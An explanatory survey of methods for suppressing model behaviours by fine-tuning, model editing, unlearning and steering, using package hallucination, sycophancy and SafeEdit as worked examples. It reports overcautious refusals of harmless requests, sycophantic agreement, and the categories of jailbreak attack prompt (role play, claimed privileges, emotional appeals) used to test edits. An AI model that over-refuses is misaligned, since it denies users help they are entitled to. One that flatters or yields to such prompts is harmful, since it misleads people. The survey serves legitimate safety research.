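# Suppressing a Behaviour in Language and Multimodal Models by Fine-Tuning and Model Editing

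## Background: behaviours, weights and activations

Behaviour suppression means making a trained AI model much less likely to produce a specified kind of output. The output might be flattery, abuse, a picture of a subject the developer has ruled out, or a confident recommendation of software that doesn't exist. Developers often put filters around a model to catch such outputs. Other methods change the model itself by training it a little more, rewriting some of its internal numbers, or altering its intermediate calculations while it runs.

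Anyone can check whether a language model has invented the name of a software package, because programmers download packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as PyPI, which serves the language Python. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that Meta offers for download. When asked for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, the model gave some real names (cffi, iris) and two, ecmwfr and pyeawr, that were not Python packages. A programmer who tries to install pyeawr gets an error message if nobody has registered the name. If an attacker has noticed that models tend to produce the name and has registered it, the programmer installs the attacker's code.

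This happens a lot. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites a test in which 16 models made over a million package recommendations, and 19.7% of the packages did not exist. Larger models do better, up to a point. Among the models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the rate in the Qwen family fell from 47.9% to 27.6% between the smaller model and the larger. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, put made-up packages and software features into their requests and counted how often 17 models played along: 88% of the time for the smallest models, and still 61% for the largest. (Those prompts plant the false name, which *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls induced hallucination. The weather case is the natural kind: the prompt never mentioned pyeawr.)

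So what could a developer change to stop it? That depends on what there is inside a model to change.

### From a prompt to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces a name like pyeawr piece by piece, and no step checks the registry unless someone has connected the model to it.

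Weights, also called parameters, are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt. Training runs the model on an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable, a procedure called gradient descent. Activations are the intermediate results that the model computes from a particular prompt. In a spreadsheet, the weights would be the formulas, and the activations would be the values that appear in the cells once someone enters the inputs.

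Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers (96 of them in GPT-3). Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers: 768 in the smallest GPT-2, many thousands in large models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the rest of the journey in terms that later work has largely kept. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one layer:

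h(after the layer) = h(before it) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. This is how the vector at the end of the weather prompt comes to contain information about "ECMWF", which appears many tokens earlier. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector and a stored vector for that token, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

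Because the final vector is a sum, one can look for the terms that contribute most to an unwanted token and try to shrink them. But later layers compute their contributions from what earlier layers added, so removing one term also changes terms from later layers.

### An MLP layer as keys and values

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, and many editing methods rest on one particular reading of them. It comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. An MLP layer has two weight matrices. Call the rows of the first one keys, k₁, k₂ and so on, and the rows of the second one values, v₁, v₂ and so on. For an incoming vector x, leaving out some constants, the layer computes

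MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

and f is a simple function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The coefficient mᵢ is large when x matches key i, and the layer then adds a large helping of value i to the stream. Keys and values are weights. The coefficients are activations, different for each prompt.

To find out what the keys match, Geva, Schuster and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model and retrieved the training sentences that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these sentences and found at least one for every key. A key in layer 6 responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to television shows. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues then worked out how a value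 affects the output. If the stream is converted to probabilities at that layer, adding mᵢvᵢ multiplies the probability of a token w, whose stored vector is e, by exp(mᵢ × (e·vᵢ)), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. So each value pushes some tokens up and others down, by an amount that depends on the prompt. One value in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

The same experiments make it unlikely that deleting a single value would stop a model from inventing packages. In the 16-layer model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 key-value pairs, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value. In GPT-2, annotators could connect only 37% of the values' top tokens with a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors, so the signal is real but noisy. Newer models also compute the coefficients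 differently. In the layer that Liu and colleagues write out, two matrices together produce the coefficients and a third holds the values, but the output is still a weighted sum of the values.

### Four places to intervene

The developer of the coding assistant could start with the prompt: add an instruction, paste in a list of real packages, or have the model check its first answer. These methods leave the model unchanged but add time to every query. Another approach also leaves the model unchanged but controls its output, as *PackMonitor* does with package names during generation. This may well be the better fix for package names, and Dasu and colleagues recommend checking them against registries whatever the size of the model, but flattery can't be checked against a registry.

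The developer can also change the activations, by adding a vector to the residual stream or subtracting one while the model runs. This vector is usually a direction, meaning a vector whose presence in the activations is associated with some concept or behaviour. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) reports that early work found such directions by taking the difference between the activations on opposing prompts.

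Third, the developer can freeze the original weights and train a small module beside them. Fourth, the developer can overwrite the original weights.

The last three are closer relatives than they look. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that the basic step inside a transformer multiplies a vector h by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b, and that all three interventions fit one equation:

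new output = (W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb)

A steering vector is a Δb. An added LoRA (low-rank adaptation) module supplies a ΔW that is the product of two thin matrices, and a direct rewrite may change anything in W or b. The second MLP matrix of the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 by 768 entries, so a full rewrite involves about 2.4 million numbers, while a LoRA update of rank 8 has 30,720 and a steering vector has 768. More importantly, ΔW multiplies h, so a weight change can act strongly on questions about packages and hardly at all on questions about cooking, whereas a plain steering vector adds the same vector whatever the prompt.

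When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of each kind of intervention on two mid-sized models, the target behaviour shifted and the text got worse. For example, a model pushed gently towards praise writes a kind restaurant review, but if it is pushed much harder, it strings together happy words without reviewing anything.

Who controls the model also matters. Steering works only while the software running the model applies it, and a user can detach a separate module. Changes to the weights are saved in the model file itself, which is an advantage if the developer plans to publish the model for anyone to download.

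### Fine-tuning, editing, unlearning and steering

Four terms cover most of this work.

| Term | What changes | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, some of them, or an added module, by further gradient descent on new examples | Whatever the examples demonstrate, suppression included |
| Model editing (also knowledge editing) | Usually a few weight matrices, on the basis of one or a few examples | One altered fact or behaviour, with the rest as before |
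| Unlearning | Usually the weights, by any of several routes | A model that acts as if it had not learned specified material |
| Steering | Activations during a run; the weights stay frozen | More or less of a concept or behaviour while the intervention is on |

The terms overlap because fine-tuning and steering refer to methods, while editing and unlearning refer to goals. A procedure's label is therefore a weak guide to what it does to the weights. Liu and colleagues present their package fix as model editing, but it trains LoRA modules by gradient descent at five chosen places in the model, which is fine-tuning. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) uses an editing technique to unlearn, by remapping the unwanted knowledge to a harmless "safe state". Researchers still often treat editing and unlearning as separate problems, a habit that *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) criticises.

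### Suppressing an output and removing what produces it

A model that no longer writes abuse may still contain everything needed to produce it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between targeted removal, which takes away the effect of particular training data on the weights, and targeted suppression, which keeps some kind of content out of the output. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. In the paper's example, a new model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something that looks like him, because models generalise from the rest of their training data.

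Removal is an odd goal for the coding assistant. *Importing Phantoms* defines an invented package as one that the model could not have trained on, so there is no document to take out. The model presumably produces pyeawr through a general ability to make up plausible names, which a programmer naming a new project would want it to keep. Suppression is therefore the sensible aim. Removal makes more sense for instructions for designing a virus, because a determined user may find a way to recover an ability that is only suppressed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, argue that ordinary safety fine-tuning bypasses the weights behind toxic text and leaves them largely in place.

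Deleting knowledge from a model also leaves a gap, because a user can supply the same knowledge in the prompt. The essay *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* describes a hypothetical chatbot whose developers have scrambled every fact it held about where poisonous mushrooms grow. A user can still paste in a document on the subject and ask the chatbot about it.

Retraining a model without the offending data is the "gold standard" in unlearning research (the scare quotes are from Bogen and colleagues). It is often prohibitively expensive for today's models, and one retraining may not be enough. Thousands of people might ask a company to delete their data over time, which would mean many training runs even if the requests were batched. Retraining also doesn't guarantee what the new model will output, as the Spiderman example shows. To remove a behaviour this way, someone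 would first have to identify discrete pieces of data to exclude, but a tendency to flatter is a pattern spread over a great many texts, most of them unobjectionable on their own.

### From single facts to behaviours

Early work on model editing aimed at smaller changes than suppressing a behaviour, such as correcting a single fact. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) defined the task in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, after two forerunners in 2020, and gave the cost of retraining as one reason for it. In one of their examples, a model asked for the capital of Namibia answered "Namibia". They trained a second network to predict a weight change that would correct the answer to "Windhoek", even when the question was reworded, without affecting other answers. ROME and MEMIT followed in 2022. ROME rewrites a single fact inside one MLP layer, while MEMIT handles many facts at once. Both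 build on the key-value reading of MLP layers.

Behaviours were an early but minor subject of model-editing research. In 2022 Geva, Caciularu and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by increasing the coefficients of ten values in the model. According to *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, most editing research around 2023 still dealt with facts in small language models, and editing personality, opinions and beliefs was a suggestion for future work.

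Model editing was extended to behaviour in March 2024, when Wang and colleagues applied it to toxic answers. Methods for editing facts use the subject of the sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, to choose where to edit. A prompt designed to trick a model into a harmful answer may be several sentences long and have no such subject, so Wang's team compared the model's activations on a safe and an unsafe answer and edited the layer where the two differed most.

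Package names, which Liu and colleagues addressed in 2026, add a further difficulty because, unlike the Namibia example, they have no single right answer to write in. Many lists of packages would suit the weather prompt, and one reply can mix real and invented names. The developer therefore has to decide which parts of the output to change and which to keep before editing.

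## Specifying the behaviour and the tests before changing the model

A developer who wants a model to invent fewer package names can state in one line that every name in the answer must be in the registry. No such rule exists for flattery, so before changing the model's weights, someone has to decide what counts as flattery, collect prompts that provoke it, write better replies and choose how to score the result.

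### What counts as flattery

Researchers call flattery by language models sycophancy, but they don't agree on what it covers. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviewed studies that measured it and found no systematic definition. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) gives a typical working definition: agreeing with or validating the user's view regardless of its accuracy, ethics or reasonableness. A second language model scores each reply from 1 (balanced) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with everything). This definition is enough for grading, but it combines several habits. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) scores four of them separately: dropping a correct answer when the user objects, validating the user's feelings and perspective, giving indirect replies instead of clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing uncritically.

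Of the four behaviours, validation is the one that a model may not need to stop. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it. A good reply states that the earth is round and is kind about the humiliation. A test that counts any acknowledgement of feelings as sycophancy would penalise that kindness, and training against the test could make the model correct but cold. *FIGS* therefore sets out ten rules, scored on two separate scales. Seven concern whether the model's judgements follow the evidence, and three concern whether it responds accurately and respectfully to what the user has shared.

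The rules also show how easy it is to specify the wrong behaviour. Suppose a user insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent. The model should keep that position if the user just repeats the accusation, but revise it if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to missing the deadline deliberately. A dataset containing only the repeated accusation could teach a model never to revise its position.

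### Prompts to change and prompts to leave alone

The target set contains the prompts on which the behaviour should change. Many methods also need a contrast pair for each prompt, which consists of a bad response and a good one. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, built their sycophancy data from public collections of questions. They had a language model add a false belief held by the user to a copy of each question, then collected replies from Google's Gemini to both versions. A judge model checked that one reply was sycophantic and the other wasn't. They then attached the good reply to a reworded version of the prompt containing the false belief, so that each training example showed the model what to write where it would otherwise have agreed.

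Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, started with only a description of the behaviour, such as a topic (bananas) and a sentiment (negative). They had a chatbot generate ten positive and ten negative opinions on each of 15,989 topics. The opinions didn't always have the requested sentiment, so they relabelled them with a sentiment classifier.

The retain set holds prompts on which the model should behave as before. Random questions make a weak retain set, because an edit about packages is unlikely to change the answer to a question about boiling eggs. Near misses, which resemble the target but call for no change, are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues include some, such as asking for the class of one warship after an edit about the class of another.

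Some near misses are about the edited subject itself. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) tested SERAC, the method from Mitchell's team, which stores edits in a list and uses a small classifier to decide whether a new prompt falls under one of them. SERAC preserved the model's behaviour on 89.3% of questions about neighbouring subjects, but on only 33.1% of unrelated questions about the edited subject. The classifier had probably learned to react to the subject's name. Adding negative examples to its training data raised the second figure to 63.4%, which is a good reason to put near misses in the training data as well as the tests.

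When the aim is to refuse harmful requests, the near misses are harmless requests that contain alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a program. *OR-Bench* (2024) mentions a shopkeeper who wants to know which shoplifting methods to look out for. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) pairs some of its 580 prompts with harmful twins, made by removing or altering whatever made the originals safe. The prompts in each pair are hard to tell apart by vocabulary alone, so a model has to respond to the meaning. Testing one wording of each near miss may not be enough. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most collections test each prompt on its own, so they can't show whether a small rewording flips the model from answering to refusing.

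### What the model should produce instead

A refusal is the easiest replacement to write, since almost the same sentence will do for every prompt. But it leaves users with legitimate requests without help, and the refusals can spread to unrelated questions. After Wang and colleagues edited the language model Mistral-7B with refusals as the desired output, it tended to refuse even when asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court.

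Refusing also makes the outcome depend on how the request sounds. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, put the same question about igniting pyrotechnic material to OpenAI's o3 in two wordings. The model answered the dry technical version in full and refused the blunter one. For GPT-5, OpenAI taught three kinds of response: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning each reply earned a reward of

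reward = helpfulness × safety

with both factors between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe reply scores zero however helpful it is. If a bare refusal has a safety of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.1, it earns 0.1, while an equally safe reply with useful alternatives might earn 0.6.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers, who didn't know which model was which, rated 90% of replies safe with the new method and 87% with refusal training. The reviewers found the new method's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the comparison was fairly well controlled. The new method takes more preparation, because it needs a written policy for each kind of content and graders for both safety and helpfulness. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a smaller change, adding explanations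 and alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

When a question has a correct answer, as with the capital of Namibia, giving that answer serves the user best. But someone has to find and check it, and the model may not already know it. One of the comparison methods used by O'Brien and colleagues drops training questions whose true answer the model doesn't already know.

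The remaining choice is to lower the probability of the bad response without supplying a good one. This saves the work of writing replies, but the probability shifts to other responses, so a model that has become less likely to write pyeawr may write another invented name. Mitchell and colleagues lowered the probability of opinions with the wrong sentiment while raising the probability of opinions with the right one.

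The scoring rule has to match the chosen behaviour. In *SafeSearch* (2025), a system declined to help imitate dangerous chemical reactions for a video but offered safe ways to get a similar effect. The OR-Bench scoring counted this as a refusal, although it was arguably the helpful reply the developers wanted. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives written rules for such borderline cases. A warning followed by an answer doesn't count as a refusal, and garbled text counts only if it clearly declines.

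### Reliability, generalisation, locality and portability

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, give formulas for the four standard scores. Write f(x) for the original model's answer to prompt x, f′(x) for the edited model's answer, and y* for the answer wanted. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it isn't. Then

- reliability = average of 1{f′(x) = y*} over the prompts used for the edit
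- generalisation = average of 1{f′(x) = y*} over rewordings of those prompts
- locality = average of 1{f′(x) = f(x)} over unrelated prompts
- portability = average of 1{f′(x) = y*} over prompts whose correct answer y* follows from the edit

Suppose a model answers "pyeawr" when asked which Python package reads GRIB files, a common format for weather data. The developer edits the model to answer "cfgrib", a real package, and then runs 17 prompts.

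| Score | Prompts | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited question | "cfgrib" | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Generalisation | Four rewordings | "cfgrib" three times, "pyeawr" once | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Locality | Ten questions on other subjects | Nine answers unchanged | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Portability | "Write the install command" and "Write the import line", both for a GRIB reader | Install command correct, import line still names pyeawr | 1/2 = 0.50 |

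*SAKE* (2025) notes that locality compares the edited model's answers with the original model's, not with the correct answers. If the model was wrong about boiling eggs before the edit and gives the same wrong answer afterwards, the edit counts as a success on that question.

An edit can score high on one measure and low on another. When Yao and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning a single layer gave 99.9% reliability and 97.5% generalisation on one dataset, but only 1.0% locality. On another dataset, the editing method SERAC scored about 90% on both reliability and generalisation, but only 5.5% on questions that needed one further step of reasoning. In their example, an edit changes the university a man attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the model should then infer that he spent his student years in Ann Arbor instead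 of Dublin.

*ROSE* (2026) still uses the same definitions of reliability and locality for models that take an image along with the text. These definitions assume a single correct answer, but a test of behaviour rarely has one. Instead of comparing the reply with y*, researchers usually use a classifier to decide whether it is acceptable.

Locality needs a different adjustment, because exact matching can miss real changes. Suppose a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 before an edit, and 0.9 and 0.1 after it. The most likely answer is the same, so exact matching finds no change. Mitchell and colleagues therefore use KL divergence for free conversation. If p(w) is the probability of an output w before the edit and q(w) its probability afterwards,

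KL = sum over w of p(w) × log(p(w)/q(w))

This is zero when nothing has changed and about 0.31 in the yes/no case. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2025) likewise switched to differences in probability when exact matching gave every method it tested the same score.

### SafeEdit, a worked design

Wang and colleagues built SafeEdit to test whether an edit can stop a model from giving harmful answers. They started with nine categories: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activities, ethics, privacy, pornography and politics. GPT-4 wrote 60 questions for each, or 540 in all. (The politics category is loose. Its description covers political views, figures and policy decisions in general, without naming a harm.)

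Many models already refuse a plainly harmful question, so the team also collected 48 attack prompts, which wrap a question in a context designed to make the model answer. Of these, 38 rely on a pretence, such as role play. The others disguise the task, claim special privileges for the user or appeal to the model's supposed emotions. Each adversarial input, [q, a], is a question q placed inside an attack prompt a.

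SafeEdit pairs each input with a safe and an unsafe response. GPT-4 wrote the safe response under instructions to apologise, decline and explain why, so the replacement behaviour is a refusal with a reason. The unsafe response came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that mostly complied with the attacks. The retain set consists of ordinary instructions from a public collection.

To score replies, the team trained a classifier C on 1,800 responses. Two people labelled each response, and a third settled disagreements. C reached about 97% accuracy, against 86% for the existing classifier it started from. The main measure, defence success, is

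DS = average of 1{C(f′([q, a])) = safe}

over the inputs used for editing, which makes it a form of reliability. Four generalisation tests use the same formula with different inputs. Here q′ is a different question and a′ a different attack prompt, and the scores are Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model, before and after fine-tuning one layer.

| Test | Input | Safe before | Safe after |
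|---|---|---|---|
| Defence success | [q, a] | 44.4% | 97.7% |
| Question alone | q | 84.3% | 89.7% |
| Other attack prompt | [q, a′] | 22.0% | 47.5% |
| Other question | [q′, a] | 46.6% | 96.5% |
| Both changed | [q′, a′] | 21.2% | 38.8% |

Changing the question barely affects the score, but changing the attack prompt halves it, so the model seems to have learned to recognise one attack rather than to avoid harmful answers. Defence success alone would make the fix look nearly complete, and a single generalisation score averaged over all four tests would have hidden the difference between changing the question and changing the attack prompt.

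SafeEdit checks for side effects by measuring the fluency of the replies and performance on general-knowledge questions and summarisation. These tests don't include near misses, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A model that refused to explain how to kill a Python process would score no worse on these tests, so a developer using SafeEdit would do well to add a set of near-miss prompts.

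### Holding the tests back

If a test prompt also appears in the training data, the model may score well only because it has memorised the reply. A random split doesn't prevent this when prompts share parts. SafeEdit's inputs, for example, combine questions with attack prompts, so a random split would put the same attack prompts in both the training and test sets.

Wang and colleagues split the parts first. In each category 30 questions went to training, 20 to validation and 10 to testing, and each of these sets got 15 attack prompts of its own, with the last three kept in reserve. Combining them within each set gives:

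- training: 30 questions × 9 categories × 15 attack prompts = 4,050 items
- validation: 20 × 9 × 15 = 2,700 items
- test: 10 × 9 × 15 = 1,350 items

Pairing every one of the 540 questions with each of the 45 attack prompts would have made 24,300 inputs, but the team used only a third of these to keep the sets separate. The validation items are for choosing settings such as the strength of an edit. A developer who tried twenty settings and kept the one that did best on the test items would in effect be training on the test set.

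In SafeEdit, editing methods that work from a single example take that example from the test set, so their defence success is always measured on a prompt the method has seen. Only the tests with changed inputs measure the edit's effect beyond that prompt. To compare these methods with ordinary fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues made an additional test set that overlaps with neither the editing examples nor the fine-tuning data.

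The choice of tests matters as much as the split. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of neurons in Google's Gemma-2-2B and measured how often the model preferred a sycophantic answer to a neutral one. The rate fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. A developer who picked the benchmarks after seeing these numbers could leave politics out and report a success.

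## Training objectives that make a behaviour less likely

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number the developer designs to be low when the model does the right thing. Training on the same set of bad replies can produce a model that answers sensibly or one that writes gibberish, depending on how the loss penalises those replies.

Here p(b) and p(g) are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to a bad reply b and a good reply g to the same prompt, and q(b) and q(g) are the probabilities that the original model gave them. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is usually tiny, so the formulas use its natural logarithm.

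### Training on replacement answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to write the good reply:

loss = −log p(g)

At each position in the good reply, gradient descent raises the score of the reply's token in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. These changes shrink as the model learns the reply, so training is stable.

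SFT on a good reply lowers the probability of the bad reply only where the two first differ. Suppose a user insists on a wrong date, and the model should begin "Actually" but tends to begin "You're right". SFT makes "Actually" a more likely opening. It doesn't train what the model writes after "You're right", because the good reply doesn't contain those words, so a model that does start by agreeing will probably continue to agree.

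Stock replies can also spread to prompts where they don't belong. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used TOFU, a test in which a model that has learned facts about 200 made-up authors must forget some of those authors. Models trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors tended to give the same answer to commonsense questions.

### Pushing the bad reply down

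Unlikelihood loss penalises the bad reply one token at a time. If the model gives a bad token probability p, then

loss = −log(1 − p)

Gradient ascent instead runs ordinary training backwards, so that the model unlearns the bad reply as a whole:

loss = log p(b)

The two look similar, but they push on a bad token's score with very different strengths.

| Probability of the bad token | Push from unlikelihood (p) | Push from gradient ascent (1 − p) |
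|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood loss has less effect on a token as the token becomes rarer, and the loss can't go below zero. This makes it fairly safe, but also weak against tokens that are already rare. A token with a probability of 1% still appears about once in a hundred samples, yet the loss does little to reduce it further. The loss can also suppress tokens that correct outputs need. For example, if the model writes the invented package name pyeawr as "py" followed by "eawr", penalising "py" would also make real packages such as pygrib less likely, so the developer should penalise only "eawr".

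Gradient ascent makes its strongest updates when the bad reply is already very unlikely. Its loss has no minimum, because the model can always lower it by making the bad reply another ten times less likely. These further updates are useless, but they keep changing the model's answers to other prompts because all prompts share the same weights.

When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget 1% of the TOFU authors, forgetting was best after six training steps and then got drastically worse. The model's general performance also fell, and models trained this way tend to end up repeating words or writing gibberish. The team calls this catastrophic collapse. A developer can stop training early, but the right moment varied from case to case, and the team found no pattern.

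### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a fix, pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but takes smaller and smaller steps:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p(b)/q(b))^β)

Here β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss can't fall below zero. For each bad reply, its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

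2p^β / (p^β + q^β)

with p and q short for p(b) and q(b).

When β = 0.1, the factor starts at 1 because p equals q. Once log p(b) has fallen by 10, p/q is e⁻¹⁰ and (p/q)^0.1 is e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so the factor is 2 × 0.37/1.37, or about 0.54. Once log p(b) has fallen by 50, (p/q)^0.1 is about 0.0067 and the factor is about 0.013.

To see what this does over a whole training run, suppose that a full gradient-ascent step always lowers log p(b) by 1. (Real steps vary, so this is only a rough calculation.)

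| Fall in log p(b) | NPO factor | Steps with gradient ascent | Steps with NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 10 | about 14 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 20 | about 42 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 50 | about 760 |

After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent would have lowered log p(b) by 1,000 and NPO by about 53. For a reply of 25 tokens, a fall of 50 makes each token about a seventh as likely as before, on average, and the whole reply about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely. Lowering the probability further gains nothing, and by then NPO barely lowers it. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple classifier, whose weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. NPO also scales the updates for each bad reply by a separate factor, so they can shrink for one reply while training continues to suppress another.

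The protection starts late, though. The factor is 1 for every reply at the beginning, so NPO starts out as gradient ascent, and Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found that it did much of its damage to general performance in those early rounds. It also handled short replies worse than long ones. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and uses the average per token instead. For a reply of n tokens,

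loss = (2/β) × log(1 + p(b)^(β/n))

Neither version specifies what the model should write instead. After NPO training with a retain term, Zhang's model answered questions about the authors it had been trained to forget with fluent sentences containing wrong facts. This counts as success on TOFU, since a model that had never read about the authors would also guess. The same result would be no improvement in a coding assistant that invents package names, because the new names would also be wrong.

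### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the good and the bad reply together. NPO is DPO with the good reply left out. The DPO loss is

loss = −(1/β) × log σ(β × m)

where m = log(p(g)/q(g)) − log(p(b)/q(b)) and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The margin m measures how much the model has shifted towards the good reply relative to the bad one. Each step raises log p(g) and lowers log p(b), both multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(βm)). This factor is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the margin grows.

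The loss depends only on the margin, which can grow even as the good reply becomes less likely. Suppose log p(b) falls by 25 and log p(g) falls by 5. The margin is then 20, and with β = 0.1 the factor scaling the gradient has dropped to 0.12, so the updates shrink as they would if training had succeeded. But the good reply is now about 150 times less likely than before, and the lost probability has gone to some third reply that nobody examined.

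*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reprints a proposal in which a researcher avoids DPO for this reason. The researcher cites a case in which DPO on small sets of pairs cut a Llama model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding the SFT loss for the good reply would penalise such a fall, so it is a sensible precaution when producing the good reply matters as much as avoiding the bad one.

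### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and trains the activations at a chosen layer. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, set out its loss, which in simplified notation is

loss = |a − c·u|² on target text + α × |a − a₀|² on retain text

Here a is the model's activation vector, a₀ is the original model's vector for the same text, u is a fixed random vector, and c and α are constants that the developer sets. The first term pulls the activations on target text towards c·u, so later layers receive much the same meaningless vector whatever the text is about. The pull weakens as the activations approach c·u, so training doesn't push them ever further, as gradient ascent does. The second term keeps the activations on other text close to their original values.

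RMU needs only text on the unwanted subject, not examples of bad replies, which suits it to suppressing dangerous knowledge. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that RMU lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's scores on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity while largely preserving its general knowledge. But the developer has to find suitable layers by trial and error. Fang and colleagues also say that existing unlearning methods often leave a model giving random or incoherent answers.

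RMU looks like a poor choice for suppressing flattery. Models flatter people who ask about ordinary things, such as an essay they have written. Scrambling the activations on those prompts would stop both the flattery and the useful feedback.

### Protecting the retain set

RMU has a retain term built in. The other objectives usually get one as an addition:

total loss = loss on the target set + λ × loss on the retain set

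where λ sets how much the retain set counts. One option is replay, which means continuing to train on ordinary prompts and answers with the SFT loss. Another is the KL divergence between the current model's predictions and the original's on retain prompts. Replay teaches the answers in the dataset, while the KL term holds the model to its own earlier answers, mistakes included. At the start the two models are identical, so the KL term exerts no force, and it begins to resist only as the model drifts.

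Gradient ascent with replay is called gradient difference (GradDiff). On the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the authors, Fan and colleagues measured a general performance of 0.62 for the original model, zero after gradient ascent alone and 0.56 after GradDiff. Replay preserved most of the model's abilities, but the model still failed the test of forgetting badly.

When Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with replay, raising the retain term's weight λ from 0 to 2 improved general performance and also forgetting, which a heavier retain term might be expected to weaken. They suspect that replay preserves the model's sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the result resembles a model that never learned them. Between 2 and 5, forgetting got worse again. Several values of λ are therefore worth trying before concluding that an objective is too weak or too destructive.

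Fang and colleagues' method, KUDA, instead handles the conflict by filtering the gradient before each update, removing much of the component that would change how the edited layers respond to retained text. Like a retain term, this filtering depends on having the right examples, including near misses.

### How the objectives compare

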